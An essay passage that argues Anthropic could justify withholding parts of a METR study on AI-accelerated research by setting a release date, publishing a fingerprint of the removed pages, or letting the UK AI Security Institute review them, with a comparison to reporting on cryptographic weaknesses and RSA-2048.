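Secrecy is easier to justify when it has a clear purpose and a natural end. Security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until people have had time to fix it, because publishing them sooner would help attackers. Once the important systems have switched, the companies can publish their methods for cryptographers to check. Anthropic has given no date after which METR may publish the missing evidence. It could set one, and in the meantime publish a digital fingerprint of the removed pages, a short code that would let readers check, once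 the pages are released, that they had not been changed.

Even after a government confirmed the cryptographic weaknesses, the public did not know how worried to be about them. An agency can confirm that a discovery is real without telling a bank which systems to replace first. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

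Anthropic could arrange a similar check of METR's study without sending the evidence to Byrne's committee. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with the company on the safety of its models, could read the full report and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions. The institute could probably confirm that progress had sped up and that METR's range was reasonable. Confirming the 80% would be harder, because even Anthropic's researchers could not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.
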